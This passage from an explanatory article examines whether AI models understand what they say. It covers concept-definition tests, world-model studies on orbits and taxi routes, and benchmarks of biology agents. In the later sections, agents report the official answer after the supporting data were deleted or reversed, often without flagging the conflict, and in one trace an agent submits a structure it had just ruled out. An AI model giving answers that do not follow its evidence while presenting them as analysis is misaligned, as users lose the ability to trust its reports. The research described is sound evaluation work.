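| Psychological biases | 35% | 16% | 29% |

The models recognised game-theory concepts fairly well but were terrible at constructing examples of them. The reverse was true for psychological biases. If the models generally didn't understand the concepts they defined, one would expect more similar results across the tasks. The difficulty of each task probably explains part of the pattern. A game-theory prompt might require a three-by-three table of payoffs with no repeated numbers and an exact number of optimal outcomes, and a model can get that arithmetic wrong while knowing what the concept means. For the Reddit posts, the "correct" answer was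 the majority view of three psychologists, who may not have been unanimous. The samples are also small, with one generated example per model and concept, so Gemini's 100% failure rate in game theory is based on nine answers at most.

A more basic objection is that people also define concepts they cannot apply. Students memorise definitions for an exam and then get stuck on the first problem, so a correct definition is weak evidence of understanding in people too. Mancoridis and colleagues answer the worry that their tasks were too hard by citing selected mistakes that they believe a person who understood the concept would not make. They don't report people's scores on the same tasks, so their claim that models misunderstand concepts in distinctively non-human ways is rather weakly supported.

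Even so, a correct definition did little to identify which concepts a model could use, because the models defined nearly everything correctly, including many concepts they went on to misuse. In a simulation, the researchers required several correct classifications as well as a correct definition, then checked whether the model could answer ten more questions without a mistake. The extra requirements helped only modestly. Ten in a row is a strict standard, however, since a model that is right 90% of the time would meet it only 35% of the time.

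### Whether a model agrees with itself

A model that misuses a concept may have a wrong but stable idea of it, or it may treat the concept differently from one question to the next. To find out which, Mancoridis and colleagues had nine models write five examples and five non-examples of each concept. In a separate query, they showed each model its own text and asked whether the text was an example of the concept.

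The models contradicted themselves 11% of the time (half the score of 0.22). The rate was 32% for GPT-4o and about 30% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In game theory, Claude did no better than a coin toss. The rate was 2% or less for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which are trained to reason at length before they answer.

Self-contradiction is in some ways more revealing than the error rates, because detecting it requires neither an answer key nor any assumption about how people would do. If a model writes a slant rhyme (a near rhyme) on request and later denies that it is one, at least one of those answers is wrong. Consistency is much weaker evidence of understanding, because a model can be wrong in the same way every time. Qwen2-VL contradicted itself only 6.5% of the time but failed 62% of the generation tasks, the highest failure rate of the seven models.

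The researchers also built an automated test around MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions. Whenever a model answered one correctly, it had to write five related questions, answer them and grade its answers in separate queries. It also had to grade versions of its answers to which it had added a subtle error, so that approving everything would not earn a good score. Claude, for example, correctly answered a question about second cousins. It then wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers and correctly answered that they were third cousins, but when grading that answer, it did not mark it as correct.

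On average, the grade differed from the expected one in 31% of cases. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound on potemkin understanding, because a disagreement reveals a mistake in either the answer or the grade, while a wrong answer that the model approves goes uncounted. Strictly, it is a lower bound on mistakes, since an arithmetic slip or an ambiguous question can cause a disagreement without any misunderstanding of the concept. It is also unclear why o3-mini, which almost never rejected its own examples, went wrong in 33% of cases here. Perhaps finding a subtle error in an exam answer is harder than recognising a slant rhyme.

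### Results from newer models

These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones may fail at different rates. Researchers still find gaps between describing and doing, at least in small models. *Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026) reports tests on games in which competing sellers choose where to locate. GPT-4.1-mini described a correct strategy roughly 30% of the time but turned one into correct action only once in 135 cases. GPT-5-mini acted correctly in 7% to 26% of cases, depending on the conditions.

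*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) gives a simple formula for such gaps in reasoning about other people's minds:

gap = accuracy at identifying what someone believes, feels or intends − accuracy at using it, for example to predict what they will do

A gap of zero can mean that a model is good at both or bad at both, so a tester should report the two accuracies as well. For example, GPT-5-mini in its best condition described and carried out correct strategies equally often, but only 25.9% of the time, which is a poor result.

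Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, tested larger and more recent models with near-miss definitions. They took 4,618 definitions from an international standard and made a slightly wrong version of each by deleting a phrase or swapping words for related ones. For instance, the standard says that standby redundancy keeps spare elements inoperative until a failure occurs "in a primary element", and the altered version omits that phrase. The models had to judge whether each definition was correct.

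| Model | Correct definitions accepted | Altered definitions rejected | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75% | 63% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38% | 94% | 66% |
| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | 33% | 96% | 65% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 33% | 90% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22% | 92% | 57% |
| GPT-5.2, without reasoning | 16% | 96% | 56% |

GPT-5.2 rejected nearly every definition, so its high score on the altered ones doesn't show that it knew the standard thoroughly. A program that always answered "incorrect" would have scored 100% on the altered definitions and 50% overall. Opus 4.6 had the opposite tendency, often noticing that something was missing but accepting the definition anyway.

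GPT-5.2 with reasoning accepted the altered definition of standby redundancy, but its explanation included the reference to the primary element that the definition was missing. The model evidently had the information it needed to catch the omission but did not use it. A person reading quickly might make the same mistake.

The figures probably overstate how badly the models understand the terms. Some shortened definitions are still acceptable in ordinary use, and when GPT-5.2 with reasoning rejected a correct definition, its criticism was usually coherent but too strict. The prompt that Ejaz and colleagues print has a slot for the definition but no separate slot for the term. If the models never saw the term, that would help explain why they rejected so many correct definitions.

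### Getting simple questions right every time

The best current models do far better on simple questions, but they don't always get them right. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in groups of four close variants.

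| Standard | Five best models |
|---|---|
| Right on a single try | 96% to 98% |
| Right at least once in four tries, by family | 100% |
| Right every time, across repeats and all four variants | 80.5% to 92.4%, average 86% |

The drop was often much larger for the other models. Across all 18, the difference between the bottom two standards ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

The strictest standard requires sixteen correct answers, four to each variant. A model with an independent 3% chance of error on each answer would meet it only 61% of the time. The best models met it in 86% of families, so their errors must be concentrated in certain families. But they also succeeded at least once in every family. On a small number of easy questions, a leading model can therefore find the right answer but not reliably, and someone who asks only once can't tell whether their question is one of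 these.

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, lists the main kinds as misjudging a position, direction or path (31%) and miscounting objects (23%). Many such errors are to be expected because 316 of the 544 questions include an image, but the numbers imply that questions with images went wrong about twice as often as those without. Letting models reason for longer helped much less with images than with text. Managers should therefore be warier of an answer based on a pasted chart than of one based on the numbers themselves.

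Kelly and colleagues kept a seed question only if at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 had got it wrong at least once in four tries, and only if the failure would strike people as absurd. The 86% therefore doesn't estimate how reliably models answer simple questions in general. The exam contains no definitions to compare with the applications, so it doesn't measure potemkin understanding, but it uses the same remedy of asking again in a slightly different way.

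### A test that a reader can run

The manager with the paragraph about remote work can combine these methods in a few minutes. The most important concept for that paragraph is the confounder, so the manager can ask the model about it in four ways, each in a new conversation.

1. **Definition.** Ask what a confounder is.
2. **Application.** Ask for a likely confounder in the personnel records and an explanation of how it could make remote workers less likely to resign even if remote work had no effect. Seniority would be a good answer.
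3. **Near-miss.** Ask whether commuting strain is a confounder here. The right answer is no, since it is a mediator. Then ask the same question about seniority, since a model that always says no would pass the first half.
4. **Self-check.** Paste in the answer from step 2 without saying where it came from, and ask whether it is correct. Do the same with a copy that contains a deliberate mistake.

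The manager can learn more by repeating the questions with different wording and a different case, such as night shifts and sick leave, for which the manager has already worked out the answer. If its errors are independent, a model that gets one answer in ten wrong has about a 66% chance of answering four questions correctly, but only about a 19% chance of answering sixteen correctly.

If the model gets the definition right but the near-miss wrong, the manager should give the definition no weight. If the model rejects its own answer from step 2, the manager knows that one of the two responses is wrong, but not which one. Consistent and correct answers throughout are decent evidence that the model can handle confounders in cases like these, at least on an ability-based account of understanding. They are not evidence that the 30% figure came from the records.

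## A model that predicts planetary orbits without learning the law of gravity

In the early 1600s Johannes Kepler worked out that each planet moves around the Sun in an ellipse. His rules predicted the planets' positions very well, but they applied only to orbits. Isaac Newton later found a law from which Kepler's ellipses follow:

F = G × m₁m₂ / r²

F is the gravitational force between two bodies, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. Doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter. Together with Newton's laws of motion, this law also explains the tides and the path of a cannonball, which Kepler's rules don't cover.

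A model trained on planetary positions might learn to predict orbits, as Kepler did, without learning the law of gravity that Newton used to explain them. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether this was true of one such model. They simulated the orbits, so unlike anyone analyzing staff turnover, they knew the true law behind their data.

### Predicting orbits, then forces

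The researchers generated 10 million sequences of positions, each from a different solar system with up to ten planets. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next position in a sequence. The training data at this stage did not include forces.

The model predicted orbits in new solar systems well. Its R², the share of the variation that its predictions accounted for, was above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. A high R² is easy to get on this task, since a program that simply repeated each planet's last position would score about 0.998. But the model's squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that program's.

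The next test measured the model's inductive bias, which is a learner's tendency to favour some patterns over others when several fit the data. Suppose a learner is given a force of 36 at distance 1 and 9 at distance 2. An inverse-square law predicts 4 at distance 3, while a rule that quarters the force each time the distance grows by 1 predicts 2.25. Both rules fit the data, so the learner's guess at distance 3 indicates which pattern it favours.

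Vafa and colleagues tested the model with an inductive bias probe. They made 100 small datasets in which the answer was always a simple function of the quantities that matter in Newton's theory: masses, relative positions and relative velocities. They briefly trained a separate copy of the model on each dataset and looked at its answers for other cases. The copies often gave similar answers for orbits that differed greatly in these quantities, and different answers for orbits that were nearly the same.

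The researchers then tested the model on force directly. They gave it the true forces at 1% of the points on the orbits in our solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly. They also trained it on force strengths from thousands of simulated systems and applied symbolic regression to its predictions. Symbolic regression is a computer search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. Here, the formula could use operations such as adding, multiplying and taking sines. They ran the search on five samples of predictions, which they called galaxies.

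| Sample | Formula for the force (up to a constant) | Effect of doubling the distance |
|---|---|---|
| True law | m₁m₂ / r² | Falls to a quarter |
| 1 | [sin(1 / sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] × 1 / (1/r + m₂) | Erratic |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) | None |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48 / m₁)) | None |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) | Goes up or down in waves |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) | None |

Three of the five formulas leave out distance. To check that the search could find Newton's law, the researchers also ran it on predictions from a simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities. The search found the law in all five samples.

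Vafa and colleagues conclude that the model behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. The table is better evidence that the model doesn't use one law across samples than that it constructs a law for each. All five samples came from one trained model, and symbolic regression returns a formula whether or not the numbers follow one. If the predictions followed no simple law, the search would fit the quirks of each sample and produce a similar list.

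A physical objection is that a planet's path hardly depends on its own mass, so the model could not learn the mass from the positions, yet it needs the mass to calculate the force. The researchers partly dealt with this by including two true forces from each test system in the training data. In the solar-system test, they also rescaled each planet's forces so that the largest was 1, which removes the planet's mass from the problem. Finally, they trained another model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose motions do reveal the masses. The search then returned m₁ / eʳ, which falls with distance, as gravity does, but is still wrong.

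### Changing what the model sees

The most direct reply, *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, February 2026), traced the failure to choices in the model's design and made three changes.

1. **Coordinates as numbers.** The original model sorted each coordinate into one of 7,000 bins and treated the bins as separate words, with no initial information about which ones were neighbours. Liu and colleagues fed in the coordinates as ordinary numbers.
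2. **Noise in training.** With continuous numbers, small errors build up until the predicted planet falls into the sun or flies away. Adding random noise to past positions during training made the model much better at recovering from its own errors.
3. **A shorter memory.** They varied how many past positions the model could use, from 100 down to 2.

The researchers used linear probes to find out what the models had learned. A linear probe estimates a quantity, such as the force, as a weighted sum of the activity inside the network.

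| Quantity the probe looked for | Model with 100 past positions | Model with 2 past positions |
|---|---|---|
| Shape and orientation of the ellipse | R² about 0.998 | R² about 0.9 |
| Gravitational force | R² about 0.9 | R² about 0.999 |

With a long memory the model encoded Kepler's ellipses, and with a short one it encoded Newton's forces. A standard approximation shows why two positions can be enough:

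next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line. The last term bends the path towards the sun, and the acceleration in it is the force divided by the planet's mass. A model that is given only two positions can compute the straight line from them, but it has to add the bend itself.

Transformers can therefore represent the force, but it took a researcher who already knew the physics to choose a memory of two. The model with the long memory, Kepler's version, made better long-range predictions, so an engineer who cared only about accuracy would have chosen it.

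The new task was also easier because Liu and colleagues gave every sun the same mass, while the original simulations varied it tenfold. If the sun's mass is unknown, the model needs at least three positions to determine the acceleration. The short-memory model learned how force depends on position around a sun of that one mass, which is much less than the law of gravity.

Ziming Liu, the study's lead author, does not think a good model has to contain Newton's law. In *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, he points out that people predict the flight of a ball without solving equations. If the only task is to continue an orbit, several theories work equally well and nothing in the training favours Newton's. He suggests training on more varied motion, including chaotic systems, where drawing ellipses fails. This seems right, and in other subjects too, accurate predictions on a narrow task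 are weak evidence for any particular theory of how the thing works.

### Taxi routes through an impossible Manhattan

An earlier experiment on taxi journeys raised the same issue, and researchers have since examined the internal workings of one of its models. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) turned journeys through Manhattan into lists of directions and trained transformers to predict the next turn. One model learned from shortest routes, and another from random walks towards the destination. The first model found the shortest route for 97% of new pairs of start and destination. Almost every turn either model predicted was legal.

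A legal next move can be poor evidence that a model has an internal map of the game. Suppose two people play Connect Four on a grid with 1,000 rows until it is full. A program that keeps no record of the board and picks one of the seven columns at random will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

Vafa and colleagues therefore tried to reconstruct the street map implied by the random-walk model's routes. Their method used real streets wherever it could, but it had to add streets running in impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. When they added random mistakes to correct routes, as often as the model made them, the resulting map was much closer to the real one, so the model's mistakes were not just random.

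They also forced detours by replacing some of the model's turns with other legal ones chosen at random. The figures are the share of routes that remained valid.

| Chance of a detour at each turn | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random walks |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 99% |
| 1% | 69% | 99% |
| 10% | 8% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 97% |
| 75% | 0% | 74% |

The model that found such good routes could barely handle detours. A taxi company that tested both models only on ordinary journeys could easily have bought the wrong one.

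Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, later examined the activity inside the random-walk model, whose routes had produced the impossible map, and found a distinct pattern for nearly every intersection. To test whether the model used these patterns, they replaced the one for the taxi's current position with the one for an intersection next to the destination. In 93% of 200 cases, the model then chose the turn that would have been right from the new position. It never chose that turn without the change, and chose it only 8% of the time when they inserted patterns for random intersections.

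The model also encoded the streets. When the researchers activated an intersection and fed in a turn, the pattern that grew most was the one for the correct next intersection for 77% of streets. A separate mechanism, which they call a goal compass, encoded the direction of the destination. Without it, the model still made legal turns but had great difficulty reaching distant places.

Beckmann and colleagues found that the model drove down streets that don't exist because it was losing track of its position. The network stores more than 4,500 intersections in overlapping patterns, and on long, unfamiliar journeys the signal for the true position weakens until another intersection's pattern can overpower it. The model then makes a turn that would be legal somewhere else. Journeys in training began about 9 moves from the destination, but the journeys that produced the impossible map typically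 began 32 moves away.

Strengthening the correct position signal raised the share of journeys with no illegal turn from 91.5% to 97.3%. On a harsh version of the detour test, success rose from 63% to 72%. Errors in tracking position therefore explain part of the problem, but the model still failed on more than a quarter of the harsh detours.

The finding does not extend to the model trained on shortest routes. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably read off only 13% of intersections in a model of that kind, compared with 99.6% in the random-walk model. A model can predict shortest routes without learning much about the streets that good drivers avoid. The training method also matters. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) describes a method in which a model also predicts its own next internal state, and reports better planning and a more compact representation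 on the Manhattan data.

### What a failed probe can establish

The impossible map was good evidence that the taxi model would give bad directions on long journeys, but it was misleading as evidence that the model had no accurate map. A route can go wrong because the model's map is wrong, because the model has lost track of its position on an accurate map, or because it chooses badly among legal turns. The routes alone don't show which of these happened.

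The same caution applies to the orbit model, which might contain something like the inverse-square law that brief training failed to bring out. So far there is little sign of it. When Liu and colleagues examined how the original network represents its inputs, they could recover the coordinates only roughly (R² = 0.86). A model that represented position so imprecisely would struggle to calculate distances. But it predicted orbits extremely well, so accurate information about position must exist somewhere in the network, perhaps in a form that a linear probe can't recover.

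The failed test matters to someone who wants to use the model on new problems, whatever the network contains, because the model did not apply Newton's law even after a modest amount of further training. On an ability-based account, that is a failure of understanding, but on a model-based account it is only evidence of one.

Successful probes can also mislead. Liao and Cao (2026), in *The Objective Decides*, trained a network to predict the motion of a pendulum and found that a linear probe could read the pendulum's energy from it almost perfectly. But when they overwrote the energy signal with the value from another state, the network's next prediction hardly changed, so the network did not seem to be using that signal. They got the same result for a planet under inverse-square gravity, though the probe there was less accurate (R² of 0.80). This test can miss a quantity that the network does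 use, because the network may keep several copies of it and use the ones that were not overwritten.

This weakens the case that Liu's short-memory model works the way Newton's theory does. Its probes show that the force can be read from the model's internal state, but not that the model uses it. The model is more likely to use the force than energy, since the next position depends directly on the force. Testing this requires changing the model's internal representation of the force and checking whether the planet's predicted path bends accordingly.

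### How far this applies to large language models

The orbit and taxi models learned only from positions and directions. Large language models are trained on text that includes physics textbooks and can state the inverse-square law on request, so the orbit experiment doesn't show that they have never learned it. But they may still give good answers on familiar tasks without being able to use the underlying structure on new ones.

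Vafa and colleagues tried a small version of the orbit test on o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions of a planet and the force at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the rest. Most of the results were poor. But the prompt did not say that the numbers were forces, and the models had to produce hundreds of values in a single answer. A model that could write and run code might well do better. In the taxi study, GPT-4 solved every puzzle about seating three people. But when two sets of clues left the same seating arrangements open, it often gave different answers for each set about which further clues were possible.

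More recently, in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, Zhang (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on worlds with unfamiliar physics. The models read everyday descriptions of what happens in a world, worked out rules and used them to predict new cases. They passed 6 of 15 runs in a world where force equals mass times velocity, so a steady push produces a steady speed; 6 of 15 in a world based on Aristotle's physics; and none of 15 in a world with invented laws in four areas.

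In the hardest world, the models almost never got the direction of a change wrong, but they often got its size wrong because they reverted to real-world physics. When they reviewed their own work, they missed the error in at least two thirds of the runs that contained one. The samples are small, and language models did most of the marking, with varying reliability. Still, the orbit model had no usable law of gravity, whereas these models had one and applied it where it didn't belong.

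A manager at an unusual company could run into the same problem. If remote work reduces resignations much less there than in most published studies, a model might correctly state that it reduces them but give a figure closer to the published ones than to the company's own.

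## Agents that give the same answer after the evidence is removed

An agent is a language model that works in steps with tools, for example by writing and running code, so it can analyse data as well as discuss it. It opens the data file, calculates something and gives an answer. Even if the answer is right, it may not have come from the file. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) changed the data files for biology questions to test whether agents' right answers came from them.

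One question asked which of four genes' activity was used to identify endothelial cells, which line blood vessels, in the human hamstring tendon. The official answer was PECAM1. An agent running Claude Opus 5.5 had a file of gene activity in individual tendon cells, but Zhang and Li had deleted PECAM1 from it. The agent reported that "PECAM1 is not in the dataset's gene list". It chose PECAM1 anyway, as "the only option left", and received full marks on the benchmark.

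The answer was correct, but it lacked what Zhang and Li call evidence grounding. A grounded answer changes when the evidence for it changes, and otherwise stays the same. Anyone who collects new data needs an agent whose answers are grounded, because an agent that repeats the existing literature makes the new data pointless.

### Why one run cannot show where an answer came from

Suppose two agents analyse an original file in which the data favour the gene PECAM1. The first answers with whichever gene the data favour. The second does the same analysis and writes the same comments, but would answer PECAM1 even if the data favoured a different gene. Their complete records, including all the code, results and comments, are identical, so an inspector who reads them has to give both agents the same verdict, which will be wrong for one of them. If someone then swaps the values of PECAM1 and PAX7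 in the file, the first agent answers PAX7 and the second still answers PECAM1.

This argument doesn't depend on the gene or on how thorough the record is. Zhang and Li conclude that no score computed from a single run can establish whether its answer is grounded. The exception is a run in which the agent never opens the file, since data it never read can't have affected its answer. The hospital table had the same problem, because two causal explanations fit it.

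The proof rules out certainty from an agent's record, but a suspicious record can still be good evidence that an answer is ungrounded. Testing an agent on altered files doesn't provide certainty either, because two agents can agree on four versions of a file and differ on a fifth. Block's conversation machine is hypothetical, but real agents can also give answers that don't depend on the evidence. The Opus agent's run on the original file read like the work of a careful analyst, yet the agent gave the same answer when the gene was missing.

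### Three edits with known answers

Zhang and Li made three altered versions of the data for each question. For the tendon question they were:

| Edit | What changed in the file | Answer the data now support |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant change | Order of cells and genes; names of cells and donors | PECAM1 |
| Withdrawal | PECAM1 deleted | None |
| Reversal | Values of PECAM1 and PAX7 swapped in every cell | PAX7 |

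For other questions, they removed a whole comparison group, such as the healthy patients, or removed cells of one type until another type became the most common.

This test works only if the tester knows which answer the altered data supports. Zhang and Li therefore chose a reference statistic for each question in advance. For the tendon question, it was a gene's average activity in endothelial cells minus its average activity in all other cells, and the gene with the largest difference was the supported answer. They recalculated the statistic on every version of the file, including the raw counts stored alongside the processed values. They dropped four of their 22 candidate questions because even the original data did not support the official answer.

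Agents could also detect the edits from traces left in the files. During development, one agent discovered a swap from a file name left in the header of a compressed file. Some files also came with summaries calculated before the edit, which would still have shown the original evidence. Zhang and Li passed every file through one program that removed the summaries and wrote standard headers. They included the original files so that the format wouldn't reveal which files had been edited. Each run took place in a fresh folder without web access, and an audit of 2,944 runs found no agent that had looked elsewhere.

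### Scoring one question by hand

Ordinary accuracy is the share of runs that give the official answer on the original data. Evidence-grounded accuracy is the share that pass three conditions together:

1. The agent gives the official answer on the original data.
2. After the withdrawal, it changes its answer or states that the data do not support one.
3. After the reversal, it gives the newly supported answer.

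Zhang and Li check separately that irrelevant changes do not alter the answer. They tested six agents on the tendon question, with three sets of runs for each of five agents and one set for the sixth, 16 sets in total.

| Sets of runs | Original | PECAM1 deleted | PECAM1 and PAX7 swapped | Grounded? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (3) | PECAM1 | PECAM1, with a statement that the data don't support an answer | PAX7 | Yes |
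| GPT-5.6-Terra (2) | PECAM1 | PECAM1 | PAX7 | No |
| All others (11) | PECAM1 | PECAM1 | PECAM1 | No |

Accuracy is 16 out of 16, or 100%. Evidence-grounded accuracy is 3 out of 16, or 19%.

The two GPT-5.6-Terra runs look like elimination. The other three genes are well-known markers of other cell types, so an agent can rule them out and choose PECAM1 without measuring it. The remaining 11 runs look like recall, since the agents still chose PECAM1 when the data favoured PAX7. "Elimination" and "recall" describe patterns in the answers, and nobody observed the agents doing either.

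On the swapped file, the benchmark still scored PECAM1 as correct, so it gave full marks to the 11 runs that ignored the data and no marks to the five that followed it.

### How much of the accuracy depended on the data

The full test used 18 questions from the BAISBench benchmark about single-cell data. The Claude and GPT models ran in their makers' coding tools, and Sonnet 5 also ran in Biomni, an agent designed for biology.

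| Agent | Correct with data | Correct without data | Credit after withdrawal | Followed reversal | Evidence-grounded accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 85% | 85% | 59% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 89% | 89% | 52% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 74% | 56% | 72% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 100% | 81% | 81% | 65% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 94% | 80% | 78% | 63% | 35% |
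| Biomni (Sonnet 5) | 100% | – | 72% | 67% | 39% |

On average, the three Claude models in the coding tool were 95% accurate with the data and 83% accurate with only the question and a short background, a difference of 12 points. Evidence-grounded accuracy was 41%. Chance variation can't explain the drop, because irrelevant edits changed the answers no more often than rerunning the agent did.

After the evidence was withdrawn, the Claude agents still received 77% of the benchmark's credit. They stated in only 35% of these runs that the question could not be answered from the data, and even then they gave the official answer 84% of the time. Much of the problem came from the answer format, which required them to choose an option and had none for insufficient data. When Zhang and Li added the option "The provided data are insufficient to determine the answer", agents chose it in 57% of the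 runs with evidence withdrawn and never on the original data. Credit after withdrawal fell from 77% to 31%.

The extra option helped much less with reversals, where the data do support an answer. Without the option, the Claude agents followed the reversed evidence 61% of the time and kept the official answer 30% of the time. With it, they still earned credit for the official answer 21% of the time.

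Haiku, the least accurate model, had the highest evidence-grounded accuracy, but the ranking deserves little weight. Haiku gained part of its lead by changing its answer after evidence was removed, without saying that anything was missing. Under a stricter rule that requires agents to say so, all six scored between 17% and 28%.

### When prior knowledge should win

Good biologists also rely on prior knowledge, and they should. RHO is the gene for rhodopsin, a light-sensitive protein in the rod cells of the eye. When Zhang and Li moved its activity from rods to cones, Sonnet 5 measured RHO activity of about 55 in cones and 0.8 in rods. It still answered rods, writing that the RHO column "looks mis-annotated".

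Suppose one data file in a thousand has mixed-up labels and there is one chance in a million that the textbooks are wrong about rods. Either would explain the measurement, but the mix-up is about a thousand times more likely. Sonnet was also right to treat the column as suspect, because someone had tampered with it. Zhang and Li say their measure does not penalise prior knowledge, but a run like this one fails by that measure.

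The wording of some questions strengthens the objection. The tendon question is which gene "was used" to identify the cells, and editing a file can't change what researchers did. Anyone who takes the question literally should answer PECAM1 whatever the file contains. This is a better excuse for the agents than for the benchmark, which is supposed to measure data analysis and shouldn't include questions that a well-read person can answer without opening the file.

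But justified suspicion explains only some of the results. Most runs that kept the official answer after a reversal never mentioned a conflict. When the reversed data looked biologically ordinary, such as a change in cell proportions, agents followed them only slightly more often (67%). A biologist who overrules a measurement is expected to say so. The agents did this only partly, through a separate field where they rated how well the data supported their answer. Readers who saw only the answer would have missed these ratings. Only 13% of the runs that kept the official answer claimed full support, compared with 84% of those that followed the reversal.

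To test whether prior knowledge was interfering, Zhang and Li replaced the gene names in ten questions with codes such as G21386, in both the data and the text. The evidence stayed the same, but an agent could no longer recall what a gene was known for.

| Claude agents, ten gene questions | Real names | Codes |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without data | 87% | 27% |
| Correct with data | 94% | 91% |
| Followed reversed evidence | 58% | 93% |
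| Credit after withdrawal | 79% | 52% |
| Evidence-grounded accuracy | 39% | 69% |

The agents were almost as accurate with codes as with names, so they could evidently already do the analysis. Their prior knowledge of the genes had often overridden their findings. This explanation fits the main test less well, because agents there followed reversals about as often on questions they could answer without data (62%) as on those they could not (57%), though few questions were of the second kind. Hiding the names also removes other hints about meaning, so prior knowledge may not be the whole explanation.

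Half the credit that remained after the evidence was withdrawn came from agents that checked the three remaining genes, found that none fitted, and chose the missing one. That inference is sensible, but an agent that makes it still fails the measure if it doesn't say that the evidence is missing, which seems a little harsh.

The four synthetic problems came from GeneBench-Pro, whose data are simulated, so there was no published answer to recall. In one, Zhang and Li swapped the patients with the comparison group, which changed the true difference from 2.40 to −2.40. Opus's estimate went from 1.87 to −1.87. It changed with the evidence exactly as it should have, but both estimates were too far from the truth to earn any credit.

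These results come from 18 questions from 13 studies, out of 193 in the benchmark, plus those four problems. The 95% interval for how often Opus follows a reversal runs from 39% to 80%, which is far too wide to rank the models. The failure after withdrawal is better supported. For each of the five models run in the coding tools, even the low end of the interval has the model keeping at least 39% of the credit after the evidence is withdrawn. These results don't show how often agents ignore evidence in other fields or on questions nobody has answered before.

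Training may make agents less likely to repeat an answer after the evidence for it is removed. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) describes an agent that had named the birthplace of a museum's founder. After the researchers deleted the sentence giving the birthplace, the agent replied that the evidence identified the founder but not where she was born. Its training had not included edits like this. The researchers offer the case as an illustration, not as a measure of how often the agent responds this way, and they report that the agent still handled changes in a claim's scope badly.

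The manager with the remote-work paragraph can use the same two tricks, reversing the data and hiding the names. Swapping the labels "remote" and "not remote" throughout the records turns a resignation rate 30% lower among remote workers into one 43% higher (1 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 1.43). If the model still reports that remote workers resign less, it isn't describing the file. Next, the manager can rename the columns A, B and C, and ask how A is related to C. If the model finds the reversed pattern only when it can't see the words "remote work", its associations with remote work were probably overriding the data.

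### Evidence that agents collect and don't use

A record can't prove that an answer is grounded, but it can contain visible mistakes. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, looked for such mistakes in agents' traces, the step-by-step records of what an agent wrote, which tools it called and what came back. They ran agents more than 25,000 times in eight domains. In some domains the agent had to follow a known procedure, such as a molecular simulation, and in others it had to form and test hypotheses, for example to identify the ions in an unknown solution or the structure of a molecule.

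Their headline figures describe how many traces contained a given pattern:

- In 68%, the agent collected evidence and did not use it.
- In 53%, it made a claim that it never tested.
- In 26%, it revised a belief after evidence against it.

These percentages come from about 620 traces, not from all 25,000 runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled each step in a trace as, for example, a hypothesis, a test, a piece of evidence or a judgement. It then drew links between the steps, such as "this evidence informs that judgement". A program searched the resulting diagrams for patterns. Evidence with no link to a later step counted as unused, and a hypothesis with no link to a test counted as untested.

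In some individual traces, agents ignored evidence they had requested or contradicted their own conclusions. In one, an agent trying to identify a molecule requested a list of 20 candidates, which included the right one, then guessed structures one at a time without consulting the list. In another, the agent proposed a structure that should have produced a signal from six hydrogen atoms, but the experiment showed three. It wrote "So this isn't isopropyl ester", then submitted isopropyl ester as its final answer.

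The percentages are harder to interpret because, as Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* explains, the 68% counts tasks in which an agent ignored evidence at least once. An agent that used each result with 95% probability would leave at least one unused in 64% of traces with 20 results. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best performer of the three models tested, had unused evidence in 81% of its traces, compared with 35% for GPT-OSS-120B. Claude also called more tools, so it had more results to leave unused.

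The labelling method probably inflates the figure too. Everything a tool returned counted as evidence, which could include a routine message that a file had been saved. Claude was instructed to leave out any link it was unsure of, and evidence without a link counted as ignored. Claude also read the traces in windows of 20 messages, so it could miss a result that an agent used much later.

The 26% has a different problem because it is a share of all traces, including those in which nothing contradicted the agent's hypothesis. An agent that guesses right the first time has no belief to revise. The published details also conflict on Claude's rate of revision after refutation, which is 41% in an appendix table and 4% in the accompanying text.

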